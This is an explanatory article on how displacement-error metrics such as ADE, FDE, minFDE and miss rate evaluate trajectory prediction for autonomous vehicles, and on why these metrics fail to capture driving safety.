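# Displacement error metrics in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles, and what they miss about safety

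## What trajectory prediction is and what displacement errors measure

Trajectory prediction, or motion forecasting, is estimating where the road users around an autonomous vehicle will be over the next few seconds. The vehicle needs these estimates because it cannot stop or swerve instantly. For example, whether it can safely enter a junction depends on where other road users will be when it gets there. Researchers usually measure a forecast's error as the distance, in metres, between a road user's predicted and actual positions at each moment. The two basic metrics are the average displacement error (ADE), which is the mean of that distance over the whole forecast, and the final displacement error (FDE), which is the distance at the forecast's last moment.

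Neither displacement error measures safety. A forecast affects safety only through what the vehicle does with it, and the experimental evidence is mixed on how closely low error corresponds to safe driving.

### Prediction inside a driving system

Many practical systems divide driving into separate modules. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence. A perception module uses readings from sensors such as cameras and lidar (a laser scanner) to estimate where the lanes run, which objects are nearby and how fast they move. A prediction module, or predictor, uses this estimate to forecast the motion of the other road users, called agents. A planner then chooses a path and a speed for the autonomous vehicle itself, called the ego vehicle, so that it makes progress without coming too close to the agents' predicted positions. Some newer systems replace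 all three modules with one trained network, but the modular design remains popular, partly because engineers can inspect and validate each module separately.

The following example shows most of the difficulties with displacement errors. The ego vehicle is about to drive straight through a junction as another car approaches from the opposite side. The oncoming car may go straight and pass in its own lane, or it may turn left across the ego vehicle's path. Its position and speed may be the same in both cases until it is quite close. If the predictor forecasts that the car will go straight, the planner can maintain the ego vehicle's speed. If it forecasts a left turn, the planner should slow the ego vehicle down.

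In the *Argoverse 2* dataset (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023), the predictor receives up to 5 seconds of history for each agent, at ten observations per second. According to the Argoverse user guide, each observation gives the agent's heading, its velocity and the coordinates of the centre of its bounding box, and a label gives the agent's type (car, bus, pedestrian and so on). Every scene also comes with a detailed map of lane boundaries, crosswalks and the drivable area. Bouzidi and colleagues include traffic lights and speed limits among the possible inputs as well.

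The predictor in such a test works from finished tracks, not camera images. An agent that perception failed to detect has no track, so it adds nothing to the error. Wilson and colleagues also guarantee that the main agent in each scene stays in view for the full 11 seconds of the recording, but on a real street the oncoming car might emerge from behind a lorry one second before it turns.

The output for each agent is a series of future positions, one per time step, up to a horizon of usually 3 to 8 seconds. Because an agent such as the oncoming car can have at least two plausible futures, current predictors return several alternative series, called modes. *MoCAR* (Xu, Cheng and Sester, 2026) formally defines the output as K trajectories with K probabilities that sum to one. K is commonly 6. In some of the six modes, the oncoming car might go straight at different speeds, while in others it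 turns left early or late.

### The formulas and what they leave out

Researchers grade a forecast against the ground truth, a record of what the agent did. This record is easy to collect. A test fleet drives through a city and logs every agent it tracks. Researchers then split the log at some moment, give the predictor the part before it, and keep the part after it as the answer. Nobody has to label the future by hand, which Wilson and colleagues give as the reason forecasting suits machine learning so well. The recording is also the one thing every dataset has, which probably helps explain why distance from it became the standard measure.

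Let a forecast cover T time steps. Write y(t) for the agent's true position at step t, ŷ(t) for the forecast position, and ‖ ‖ for straight-line distance. Then

ADE = (1/T) · Σ ‖ŷ(t) − y(t)‖, with the sum running over t = 1, …, T

FDE = ‖ŷ(T) − y(T)‖

As an example, let the oncoming car drive at 10 m/s, with the first coordinate pointing ahead along its lane and the second to its left. It goes straight on, so after one, two and three seconds it is at (10, 0), (20, 0) and (30, 0). Here are three forecasts of that path:

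| Forecast | Positions | Distances from the truth | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bends to the left | (10, 0), (20, 1), (30, 4) | 0, 1, 4 m | 1.67 m | 4 m |
| Speeds up in its lane | (10, 0), (21, 0), (34, 0) | 0, 1, 4 m | 1.67 m | 4 m |
| Runs parallel, slightly to the left | (10, 1.67), (20, 1.67), (30, 1.67) | 1.67 m throughout | 1.67 m | 1.67 m |

All three forecasts have the same ADE, because (0 + 1 + 4)/3 is 1.67. The FDE separates the parallel forecast from the other two. Reporting both numbers is useful because an FDE well above the ADE means that the error grows with time.

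The first two forecasts have the same scores on both metrics but describe very different events. In the road maps from *Argoverse* (Chang, Lambert and colleagues, 2019), ordinary driving lanes average 3.84 m in width in Miami and 3.97 m in Pittsburgh. A car that has moved 4 m to its left is therefore about one lane over, which can put an oncoming car in the ego vehicle's lane. A planner would brake if it used the first forecast and drive on if it used the second. The formulas are also symmetric, so a false alarm about a left turn gets the same error as a failure to predict that turn. If the forecast and truth in the first row were swapped, the car would turn when the predictor expected it to go straight, and every distance would stay the same.

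The difference between errors along the road and errors across it is clearer in longer forecasts. If a predictor gets the car's direction right but its speed wrong by 0.5 m/s, the forecast is 3 m too far ahead or behind after 6 seconds. The ADE is about 1.5 m, and the forecast still places the car in its lane. If the speed is right but the forecast lies 1.5 m to one side throughout, the ADE and FDE are both 1.5 m. But a car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.84 m lane has only about 1 m to spare on each side, so this forecast places it nearly half a metre into the next lane. The forecast that is wrong about the lane therefore ranks better by FDE. It also ranks better on Argoverse 2 by miss rate, the share of cases in which no mode ends close to the truth, because the limit there is 2 m.

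Lengthwise errors can still affect safety. At 10 m/s, a 3 m error is a timing error of 0.3 seconds, which could matter if the ego vehicle were to pass through a gap in front of the car. How much a metre matters depends on the manoeuvre, and neither formula has a term for the manoeuvre or the ego vehicle.

### Why numbers from different tests do not compare

Whether an ADE of 2 m is good depends on the length of the forecast, the sampling rate, and the type of road user.

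The prediction horizon has the largest effect on displacement error. If a forecast is wrong about an agent's speed by a fixed amount, the final error doubles when the horizon doubles, and if it is wrong about a steady acceleration, the final error quadruples. The constant-velocity model, a common baseline that needs no training, assumes that an agent will keep its current speed and direction. Chang and colleagues report an ADE of 3.53 m and an FDE of 7.89 m for this model over the 3-second horizon of the first Argoverse dataset. Wilson and colleagues report 7.75 m and 17.44 m over the 6-second horizon of Argoverse 2. Part of the increase comes from the scenes, since the newer dataset contains more unusual motion, but any predictor's errors would grow if the horizon doubled.

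Even with the same dataset and horizon, two baselines with the same name can have different errors. Gadzhiev and Morochko (2026), in *Learned versus Kinematic Trajectory Prediction under Reduced Observation Frequency*, also ran a constant-velocity model on Argoverse 2 and obtained 4.40 m and 11.62 m. They estimated velocity from the last two observations. Wilson and colleagues reused the original Argoverse baseline, which averages velocity over the whole history and so overestimates the current speed of a car that has been braking for five seconds. One test covered vehicles, buses and motorcyclists, while the other also included pedestrians and cyclists. A new predictor would look far more impressive beside Wilson and colleagues' baseline than beside Gadzhiev and Morochko's.

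The sampling rate affects ADE through both the history the predictor receives and the points at which its forecast is scored. Gadzhiev and Morochko trained a small neural network separately on histories with ten, five, two and one observations per second, and always scored it on the same 60 future points. Its ADE rose from 3.11 m at the highest rate to 3.75 m at the lowest. The ADE of a model that assumes constant acceleration fell from 10.24 m to 5.98 m, presumably because accelerations computed from points a tenth of a second apart are mostly noise. The scoring rate matters too. For the forecast with the speed error of 0.5 m/s over 6 seconds, the ADE is 1.53 m when averaged over ten points per second and 1.63 m over two, because the sparser points leave out the earliest moments, when the error is smallest. The FDE is the same at both rates.

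The farther an agent travels, the more room there is for error in predicting its position. A pedestrian who walks at 1.4 m/s covers about 8 m in 6 seconds, and a car in city traffic may cover 80 m. Errors also differ between types of vehicle. In *Driving, Fast or Slow?* (2026), one predictor scores 1.32 on Argoverse 2 overall and 1.51 on buses, on a version of ADE that also takes the predictor's stated probabilities into account. An overall score therefore depends on the mix of agents. Gadzhiev and Morochko count 22,932 vehicles and only 1,589 pedestrians among the 24,984 test agents of Argoverse 2, so the published average almost entirely reflects errors on vehicles. The robotaxi company Waymo gives pedestrians as much weight as cars in its own benchmark. The rules on its *Motion Prediction* page call for a separate score for each type of agent and then an average over the types.

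### From pedestrian tracking to driving benchmarks

The average and final displacement errors came to driving research from work on pedestrians. In *You'll Never Walk Alone* (2009), Pellegrini and colleagues modelled how walkers steer around one another, so that a program could track each of them through a crowd on video, and compared predicted positions with the true ones. Alahi and colleagues adopted the average error from that work for *Social LSTM* (2016), a neural network that forecast the paths of neighbouring pedestrians, and also reported the final error. Later papers followed them in reporting both. When Chang and colleagues surveyed the field for Argoverse, they noted that Social LSTM and its successor, Social GAN, had been tested only on pedestrian data and did not use a map.

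Displacement errors count a metre the same in every direction, and this did not change when they were carried over from pedestrians to vehicles. Equal weighting is reasonable in an open square, where a pedestrian may walk anywhere. On a road with lanes, an error along the lane is quite different from an error across it.

Chang and colleagues held that a predictor for driving should offer several plausible futures, so they scored the closest of K forecasts, as some earlier work had done. The resulting scores are called minADE and minFDE. They reported results for several values of K, and *Efficient Baselines for Motion Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes K = 1 and K = 6 as the standard on that dataset.

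Results on the first Argoverse dataset had begun to level off within a few years, so Wilson and colleagues released a harder successor. It doubled the prediction horizon from 3 to 6 seconds and scored predictions for five types of agent instead of only vehicles. The other two commonly used datasets are nuScenes, recorded in Boston and Singapore, and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset.

| Benchmark | Size | History and horizon | K | Main scores |
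|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 1 | 324,557 sequences | 2 s, then 3 s | 1 and 6 | minADE, minFDE, miss rate |
| nuScenes | about 41,000 scenarios | 2 s, then 6 s | 5 and 10 | minADE, miss rate |
| Waymo Open Motion | about 104,000 recordings | 1 s, then 8 s | 6 | soft mAP |
| Argoverse 2 | 250,000 scenarios | 5 s, then 6 s | 1 and 6 | brier-minFDE |

Two of the scores in the table also account for the predictor's confidence. Brier-minFDE adds a penalty to minFDE when the predictor gave its closest mode a low probability, and soft mAP (mean average precision) depends on whether the forecasts given the highest confidence are close to the actual trajectory.

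Published counts of the Waymo dataset's size disagree. Wilson and colleagues list 104,000 scenarios, while Knoche, de Geus and Leibe (2026), in *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting*, count about 576,000 scenes, 487,000 of them for training. The total driving time of 574 hours explains most of the difference. Divided by 104,000, it gives recordings of about 20 seconds each, and the larger number must refer to overlapping 9-second windows from those recordings.

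### The leaderboards in 2026

Each benchmark has a public leaderboard, and the top entries are now very close. Bouzidi and colleagues found in 2025 that less than 15 cm of error, about 4% of the width of a lane, separated the top 100 entries on Argoverse 2, and 8 cm separated the top 20 on Waymo's leaderboard.

The best scores on Argoverse 2 have improved slowly. BANet won the 2022 challenge with a brier-minFDE of 1.92 and a minFDE of 1.36 m. In a comparison that Xu and colleagues published in October 2026, which leaves out combinations of several models, DONUT scores 1.79 and 1.16 m, and DeMo scores 1.84 and 1.17 m. DONUT is slightly ahead on both metrics, but when each model is limited to one forecast per agent, DeMo has the lower final error, at 3.74 m compared with 4.06 m for DONUT.

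A gap of one centimetre may also be chance. When Gadzhiev and Morochko trained the same network repeatedly from different random starting points, its ADE typically varied by 0.4% to 2.3%, and 1% of DONUT's minFDE is about a centimetre. Their network is much simpler than the leading predictors, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that differences between neighbouring places on the leaderboard mean little. A gap of 15 cm between averages is less likely to be chance, but we can't tell from the averages whether it comes from a small improvement in every scene or a large one in a few.

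Knoche and colleagues reported in July 2026 that their model achieved a soft mAP of 0.502 on the Waymo test set, against 0.480 for the best earlier entry in their comparison. The lowest minFDE in the comparison was 1.03 m, 2 cm below the next lowest.

The competitions have become less active. Waymo's *Challenges* page announces no formal challenges for 2026, though the leaderboards stay open and the company still invites entries. The latest contests on Argoverse's *Overview* page date from spring 2025. The Argoverse 2 team has also released the true futures of its test scenes, which it had kept on a server so that nobody could train on them. Gadzhiev and Morochko downloaded them in October 2026. The validity of new results on those scenes now depends on researchers choosing not to train on the released futures.

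### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

All of these leaderboards run open-loop tests, in which a program compares the system's output with a recording and the output doesn't affect what happens next. For example, if the predictor forecasts that an oncoming car will go straight but the recorded car turned left, the program measures the distance between the predicted and recorded positions. No vehicle acts on the forecast, so the error can't cause one to brake too late.

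In a closed-loop test, the system drives, usually in simulation, and its actions change the situation it faces next. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* that the driving model receives new observations at every step and responds to them. In such a test, the wrong forecast about the oncoming car leads the planner to hold its speed, the ego vehicle enters the junction, and the next forecast starts from that worse position. Researchers can then count collisions. The simulator nuPlan, which Bouzidi and colleagues used, combines progress, comfort and the time left before a possible collision into a score between 0 and 1. The score is 0 if the ego vehicle causes a crash or leaves the drivable area.

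In a closed-loop simulation, the other agents don't have to react to the ego vehicle. In nuPlan, they can follow a simple driver model that reacts to it, or they can replay their recorded paths. With replay, the ego vehicle's choices still affect the situations it faces later, but an oncoming car will never wait for it.

The two kinds of test also differ in how often the predictor runs. In a benchmark, it makes one forecast per agent, at one moment in each scene, whereas on the road it makes new forecasts continually. If those forecasts switch between "straight on" and "left turn" from one moment to the next, the planner may brake, release and brake again. An error measured at a single moment cannot show this switching.

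Anyone who ranks predictors by open-loop error is therefore assuming that every gain in accuracy will lead to better planning, as Bouzidi and colleagues point out. When they tested several predictors in a closed loop, more accurate predictors did not always lead to better driving.

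## Scoring only the best of several forecasts

A recording shows only one of the futures that were possible. Suppose the oncoming car had a 60% chance of going straight and a 40% chance of turning left, and it went straight. A forecast of the left turn gets an error of many metres, although the turn could easily have happened. Most benchmarks therefore let a predictor submit several forecasts, called modes, and count only the one closest to the ground truth. This removes the penalty for reasonable alternatives, but it also lets a predictor lower its error without any better information about the car.

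### Why a single forecast is not enough

Suppose the car has a 60% chance of going straight and a 40% chance of turning, and the two possible endpoints are 20 m apart. If the predictor may submit only one endpoint, x metres from the "straight on" endpoint towards the other, its expected distance from the true endpoint is 0.6x + 0.4(20 − x) = 8 + 0.2x metres. This is smallest when x is 0, so the best single forecast by FDE is that the car goes straight, which leaves out the possible turn. If the two options were equally likely, every point on the line between the endpoints would have an expected distance of 10 m.

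Squared distance, a common choice for training, gives a different answer. The expected squared error is 0.6x² + 0.4(20 − x)², which is smallest when x is 8. The best forecast is now the weighted average of the two endpoints, 8 m from one and 12 m from the other, and the car will almost certainly not be there. *Winner-takes-all learners are geometry-aware conditional density estimators* (Letzelter, Perera and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general rule that a single forecast trained on squared error ends up at the mean of the possible outcomes.

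Neither forecast is much use to a planner, because one doesn't show the turn and the other puts the car somewhere it would never drive.

### How the best-of-K scores work

Let ŷₖ(t) be the position at step t in mode k. For one agent,

minADE = the smallest value, over k = 1, …, K, of (1/T) · Σ ‖ŷₖ(t) − y(t)‖

minFDE = the smallest value, over k = 1, …, K, of ‖ŷₖ(T) − y(T)‖

The benchmark then averages minADE and minFDE over all the agents it scores. With K = 1, they are the ordinary ADE and FDE. With K = 6, a predictor might submit four modes that go straight and two that turn left. If the car turns left and stops 1.2 m from the nearest endpoint, the minFDE is 1.2 m, however far away the other five modes end.

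Miss rate is the share of agents for which no mode ends inside a window around the true endpoint. Knoche and colleagues describe the two common windows. Argoverse 2 uses a circle with a radius of 2 m, while Waymo uses a rectangle aligned with the agent's true direction and sized according to its last observed speed. Under the 2 m rule, errors of 2.1 m and 30 m both count as one miss, while an error of 1.9 m is not penalized.

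### Social GAN and the variety loss

In "winner-takes-all" training, the model produces several outputs at each step, and the training procedure adjusts only the one closest to the right answer. Over time, different outputs specialise in different kinds of answer. The method is older than its use in trajectory prediction, and Letzelter and colleagues trace it to work by Guzman-Rivera and others in 2012.

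Gupta, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *Social GAN*, brought a version of it to pedestrian forecasting. They complained that existing models learned "average behavior", and they wanted a network that would produce several different paths a pedestrian might reasonably take. Their network takes random numbers as an extra input, so it can draw a new forecast each time it runs. For each pedestrian it drew k forecasts and used only the error of the closest:

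variety loss = the smallest value, over the k forecasts, of ‖Y − Ŷ⁽ᵏ⁾‖

Here Y is the whole true path and Ŷ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th forecast of it. Gupta and colleagues noted that the formula closely resembled a "minimum over N" loss from earlier work on three-dimensional shapes. They expected it to make the network produce a varied set of forecasts, because a forecast far from the truth doesn't add to the loss as long as another one is closer.

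They also scored the finished model by the closest of 20 draws, and their results show how much of an improvement can come from the scoring alone. The table gives the final error 4.8 seconds ahead, averaged over five sets of pedestrian recordings.

| Model | Forecasts scored | FDE of the closest |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 1 | 1.52 m |
| Social LSTM | 1 | 1.54 m |
| Social GAN without variety loss | 1 | 1.54 m |
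| Social GAN without variety loss | 20 | 1.41 m |
| Social GAN with variety loss | 20 | 1.18 m |

With one draw, Social GAN was no better than the older models. Taking 20 draws instead of one, with the same training, lowered the error by 13 cm, and adding the variety loss lowered it by another 23 cm. The older models made only one forecast each, so the 1.18 m and the 1.52 m measure different things. The comparison also omits the variety-trained model's error with a single draw, which would have shown whether its individual forecasts had become more reliable.

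### Which six modes get the best score

The following example shows which forecasts give a low minFDE. Suppose the oncoming car goes straight with probability 0.95, in which case it is equally likely to end anywhere along a 12 m stretch of its lane. With probability 0.05 it turns left and ends at a known point, 15 m from every "straight on" forecast. The predictor is given this distribution and may submit six modes.

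If it spaces all six evenly along the lane, each covers a stretch of 2 m, and the average distance to the nearest is 0.5 m. When the car turns, the error is 15 m. The expected minFDE is

0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 15 = 1.225 m

If it uses five modes for the lane and one for the turn, each of the five covers 2.4 m, and the average distance rises to 0.6 m. When the car turns, the error is zero. The expected minFDE is

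0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.57 m

So a predictor that includes the turn does far better, even though the turn is unlikely. If the turn has probability p, including it lowers the expected error more than adding a sixth mode in the lane when 15p is greater than 0.1(1 − p), or when p is above about 0.7%. Below that, leaving out the turn gives the lower expected error.

The threshold depends on how uncertain the car's speed is, but not on how dangerous the turn would be. If the straight path could end anywhere along 36 m, a sixth mode in the lane would reduce the average error by 0.3 m, and the turn would need a probability of about 2% to justify using that mode for it instead. Rare manoeuvres are therefore less likely to be included among the six modes when the car may brake or accelerate hard.

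In the same example, if the turn is impossible and the predictor includes it anyway, this false alarm raises its expected minFDE from 0.5 m to 0.6 m. That is a large increase on a leaderboard where neighbouring entries often differ by only a few centimetres, but the penalty is the same whether the wasted mode crosses the ego vehicle's path or runs harmlessly onto a side road.

Miss rate leads to a different choice. With a radius of 2 m, three modes cover the whole 12 m stretch. The predictor can use a fourth for the turn and reach an expected miss rate of zero, with two modes left over. It should include the turn at any probability above zero, and including an impossible turn would not raise its miss rate.

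Knoche and colleagues argue that minFDE rewards predictors for crowding modes into the most likely option, even when those modes are redundant. In this example, that holds only when the alternatives are quite rare. Training can still leave an option without a mode, as at a junction they show where a car was much more likely to go straight or turn right than to turn left. A predictor with winner-takes-all training put all its modes on the two likely options, with a very wide uncertainty around each, apparently to allow for the left turn.

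Such a predictor may have assigned the left turn too low a probability to justify a mode, or its training may have stopped at a poor solution. Letzelter and colleagues mention that winner-takes-all training can be sensitive to where the outputs start. An output that is never the closest is never corrected, so it may not learn to cover the rare option even when doing so would lower the score.

### More forecasts, lower error

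Increasing K lowers the error even if the forecasts contain no more information about where the car will go. If a car is equally likely to end up anywhere along a 12 m stretch, and the predictor spaces K modes evenly along it, the expected minFDE is 3/K metres, which is 3 m with one mode, 0.5 m with six, and 0.15 m with 20. With a 2 m threshold, the miss rate is 67% with one mode, 33% with two, and zero with three.

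Zabolotnii, Muhammad and Muhammad (2024), in *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving*, measured this effect using 18 recordings, a little over four hours in total, from their test car in the centre of Tartu, Estonia. They replayed the raw lidar data through the car's own software, so the predictors had to work with imperfect detection and tracking. Every 0.4 seconds, four published models and a constant-velocity baseline predicted the pedestrians' movement over the next 4.8 seconds. The table gives the average error of the closest forecast.

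| Model | 1 forecast | 5 forecasts | 10 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1.605 m | – | – |
| PECNet | 1.749 m | 1.637 m | 1.564 m |
| SGNet | 1.845 m | 1.390 m | 1.297 m |
| GATraj | 1.871 m | 1.133 m | 0.918 m |
| MUSE-VAE | 2.587 m | 1.909 m | too slow to run |

With one forecast each, no learned model beat the constant-velocity baseline. With ten, GATraj's error fell by about half, and all three models that could run beat the baseline. The models' ranking also changed, as PECNet's error was lower than GATraj's with one forecast but much higher with five.

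Two features of the experiment make the single-forecast results look worse than they otherwise might. Zabolotnii and colleagues used models trained on other people's datasets, because their own tracks contained too many errors for training. Also, PECNet and SGNet do not output probabilities, so the researchers picked one of each model's forecasts at random. But GATraj does output probabilities, and its most probable forecast was still worse than constant velocity.

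A minADE score therefore means little unless K is reported with it. Zabolotnii and colleagues note that older pedestrian benchmarks allow up to 20 forecasts, at least twice as many as nuScenes or Argoverse. The choice of K can determine which model scores best, even among the leading models, as with DONUT and DeMo.

### The square-root result

Scoring only the closest forecast also changes how often a predictor should forecast each outcome. This matters for models like Social GAN, which draw their forecasts at random. If a car turns left in 5% of cases, a model trained on the closest of many draws should forecast a left turn in more than the desired 5% or so of its draws.

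Thiede and Brahma (2019) proved in *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction* that when N is large, the model with the lowest expected best-of-N error (the error of the closest of N forecasts) draws its forecasts from a density roughly proportional to the square root of the true density of outcomes. Taking the square root shrinks the difference between likely and unlikely regions, so the forecasts spread out too widely. This happens because an extra forecast in a crowded region barely reduces the distance from the true outcome to the nearest forecast, while one in a sparse region can reduce it a lot.

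Thiede and Brahma checked the result with two artificial examples. In the first, the true outcomes followed a standard bell curve, and each candidate model drew from that curve raised to a different power. They measured the distance from each of 50,000 true outcomes to the nearest of 256 draws, and repeated this 100 times. The error was lowest at a power of 0.5, which is the square root.

For the other example, Thiede and Brahma used outcomes that formed two overlapping clusters and trained a small neural network on the closest of 128 draws. The network's forecasts were visibly too spread out. They then squared the learned density, which should correct the spread if the network had learned the square root of the true density. The Jensen–Shannon divergence from the truth, which is zero for identical distributions, fell from 0.1282 to 0.0191. They also found that training with 128 draws from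 the start gave poor forecasts of the clusters farther from the centre, and that raising the number gradually worked much better.

### How the result depends on dimension

The square root is exact only for outcomes on a line. A short calculation gives the corresponding power for other cases. Let p(y) be the true density, and let the predictor draw N independent forecasts from a density q(y) in d dimensions. If N is large, the expected number of forecasts within a small distance r of the point y is about

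N · q(y) · v · rᵈ

where v is the volume of a ball of radius 1 (2 on a line, π on a plane). The chance that no forecast lies that close is about exp(−N · q(y) · v · rᵈ). Integrating this chance over all r gives the expected distance to the nearest forecast, which is a constant times (N · q(y))^(−1/d).

The expected best-of-N error is therefore proportional to

∫ p(y) · q(y)^(−1/d) dy

The predictor wants to make this as small as possible, but q must still integrate to 1. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one place to another can't lower the error, so p(y) · q(y)^(−1/d − 1) must have the same value everywhere. Solving for q gives

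q(y) ∝ p(y)^(d/(d + 1))

For d = 1, the power is 1/2. Endpoints on a road lie on a plane, so d = 2 and the power is 2/3. Suppose the car goes straight in 95% of cases and turns left in 5%, and the endpoints for each maneuver are spread evenly over areas of the same size. A power of 1/2 would put about 19% of the forecasts on the turn, and a power of 2/3 about 12%.

Thiede and Brahma's proof agrees with this calculation in one dimension, the case the proof covers. There, the expected nearest distance falls in proportion to 1/N. They close by saying that the result extends to any dimension in which the distance falls as 1/N. On a plane it falls as 1/√N, so a plane does not meet their condition. The calculation also agrees with an older theorem by Zador that Letzelter and colleagues use. For squared distance and optimally placed points in d dimensions, the theorem contains the true density to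 the power d/(d + 2). The calculation gives the same power when squared distance replaces plain distance.

Thiede and Brahma repeated their bell-curve test in ten dimensions and found a best power close to 0.5 even for small N, while the calculation gives 10/11, or about 0.91. The calculation's approximation requires forecasts packed so closely that the probability density hardly changes between the actual outcome and the nearest forecast. That is hard to achieve in ten dimensions, so the test doesn't refute the calculation, but the low value remains unexplained.

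They also trained a model on recordings of highway traffic and looked for the power that best corrected its forecasts at each time step. Undoing a learned square root takes a power of 2, and undoing a learned power of 2/3 takes 1.5. The best power over all three time steps together was 2.00, which fits the square root better than the 2/3 power, and the correction made held-out recordings more probable under the model. However, anything else that makes the forecasts too wide, such as imperfect training or the smoothing used to estimate the density, would also raise the best-fitting power.

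The correction was less reliable for pedestrians. On one set of recordings, Social GAN needed powers of 2.50 and 1.63 at the first two time steps. From the third step on, sharpening its forecasts made them worse, probably because too many were in the wrong places.

These results apply to many random draws, but most driving benchmarks accept six chosen modes, so the power 2/3 is only a loose guide to what leaderboard entrants should submit. The results do show that a planner shouldn't estimate the chance of a turn by counting how many forecasts contain one. Proper scoring rules, such as the energy score, avoid this distortion because a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the distribution it actually predicts.

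### Fitting the forecasts to the score

minFDE and miss rate favour different sets of modes, so an entrant can improve one of them by changing only how it turns the predicted probabilities into six trajectories. *HOME* (Gilles, Sabatini and colleagues, 2021) does this openly. Its network produces a heatmap, a grid of half-metre cells, each with an estimated probability that the agent will end there. A separate program then picks six endpoints from the heatmap.

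To get a low miss rate, the program finds the circle containing the most probability and places an endpoint at its centre. It then sets the probability inside that circle to zero and repeats the process until it has six endpoints. The circles barely overlap, so the endpoints are spread out. To get a low minFDE, the program starts from those six points and repeatedly moves each one towards nearby probable cells, which draws the points closer together.

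On the test set of the first Argoverse dataset, the endpoints chosen for miss rate gave a miss rate of 10.2% and a minFDE of 1.45 m. Four rounds of moving the points raised the miss rate to 11.3% and lowered the minFDE to 1.36 m, with the same network and heatmap. The version with the lower miss rate took first place on the leaderboard. Gilles and colleagues also report using circles with a radius of 1.8 m, although the benchmark's limit is 2 m, because the smaller circles gave a better score.

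*The WayHome* (2023) adapts a similar method for Waymo's rules. Its program covers left and right turns less efficiently because Waymo's window is aligned with the agent's final heading, which is not available to the program in advance.

Knoche and colleagues survey how other entrants fit their outputs to the scores. Some train several models, pool all their forecasts and use k-means, a clustering method, to reduce the pool to K modes. K-means minimises the squared distance from each forecast to its cluster's centre, which is nearly the same as minimising minFDE. On Waymo's benchmark, entrants commonly produce 64 candidates and delete those that end too close to a more confident one. Some increase the deletion distance with the length of the forecast path to imitate Waymo's window, which grows with speed.

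Knoche and colleagues then measured how much such choices matter for a single strong predictor. They trained it to give the recorded future a high probability, without aiming at any benchmark score. To produce a submission, they drew 3,000 possible endpoints from its forecast and chose six that would do best on a given score if the forecast were right. These are the results on Waymo's test set:

| Aim in choosing the six endpoints | Miss rate | minFDE | Soft mAP |
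|---|---|---|---|
| Cover as many likely windows as possible | 9.0% | 1.33 m | 0.502 |
| Minimise the expected distance | 12.0% | 1.03 m | 0.165 |

The same trained network has either the lowest or the highest minFDE in the comparison, depending on how its six endpoints are chosen. The two results differ by 30 cm, more than twice the 13 cm range across the other twelve entries. A reader who saw only the minFDE might think the results came from a leading predictor and a poor one.

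The choice of outputs can change which training method looks best. On Waymo's validation set, scoring the modes directly gave a minFDE of 1.05 m for a version of the network with winner-takes-all training and 1.22 m for a version trained on probability at each time step. When the endpoints were instead chosen to minimise the expected distance, the winner-takes-all version got slightly worse, at 1.08 m, and the other improved to 1.02 m. The winner-takes-all version had placed its six modes well but predicted the probabilities of the outcomes around them less accurately.

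For this reason, Knoche and colleagues want researchers to train predictors on probability alone and to treat the choice of six modes as a standard part of the evaluation. A better score should then mean a better forecast. They have shown this to work only on Waymo's data, and their best training method tended to overfit in early trials on Argoverse 2.

The submissions by Knoche and colleagues also show that a forecast can score well without being usable. Waymo checks positions at 3, 5 and 8 seconds, so the researchers' program picks six endpoints for each of these times separately and joins them by rank into six trajectories. A car may not be able to drive through all three positions in a trajectory, and the program does not define positions for the times in between. How the program joins the endpoints does not affect minFDE. Knoche and colleagues say that these outputs are for evaluation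 and that a planner would need a different selection.

### The planner does not know which mode is closest

Gilles and colleagues make a good case for best-of-K scoring. They argue that being half a metre off in most forecasts rarely causes accidents, and that the danger is the single case where the agent does something none of the modes covered. A planner can slow down for a possible left turn only if some mode contains the turn, and ordinary FDE doesn't reward a predictor for including it when going straight is more likely. In the worked example, leaving out a turn with a 5% probability more than doubles the expected minFDE. Miss rate suits this argument better than minFDE, since it ignores small differences in position once a mode is close enough.

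The benchmark uses the recording to pick the closest mode, but the ego vehicle has to act before it knows which mode that will be. If the planner follows the most probable mode, the relevant error is the one for K = 1. For HOME, that error is 3.73 m, compared with 1.36 m for the best of six, and the miss rate is 58% instead of about 11%.

The planner can also keep clear of every mode. This is safer if the modes are realistic, but Zabolotnii and colleagues point out that a few bad ones can cause needless braking, for example when a pedestrian is walking along the pavement and one improbable mode has them stepping into the road. With fewer modes, the predictor might not have produced this false warning. Whether wider coverage helps or hurts overall depends on how the planner uses the extra modes, so it needs to be tested in closed loop.

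A planner could also weight each mode by its probability, slowing more for a likely turn than for an unlikely one. But minADE, minFDE and miss rate don't depend on these probabilities. Two predictors may submit the same six trajectories for the oncoming car, with one giving the left turn a probability of 5% and the other 50%. They get identical scores on all three metrics, although the ego vehicle might drive through the junction with the first predictor and stop before it with the second.

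## Whether the scores test the stated probabilities

Because minADE, minFDE and miss rate don't depend on the stated probabilities, two predictors that output the same six trajectories get the same scores, even if one assigns a 5% probability to the oncoming car turning left and the other assigns 50%.

### What a wrong probability costs

A planner that weighs costs would treat the two forecasts differently. Suppose that slowing down costs 1 unit, in delay and discomfort, whether or not the car turns. Keeping speed costs nothing if the car goes straight. If it turns, keeping speed costs 10 units on average, because the ego vehicle has to brake hard and may not stop in time. With a turn probability of p, the expected cost of keeping speed is 10p, so the planner should slow down when p is above 10%. It keeps its speed with the first predictor and slows down with the second. The expected cost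 then depends on how often such cars really turn:

| True probability of a turn | Predictor gives 5%, planner keeps speed | Predictor gives 50%, planner slows down |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 50% | 5 | 1 |

Too high a probability leads to needless braking, which adds 0.5 units of loss per encounter here, while too low a probability leads to a missed hazard, which adds 4. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) describes the same two harms for robots in general. An overconfident model can cause a collision during a plan that looked safe, and an underconfident one can keep the robot from making progress.

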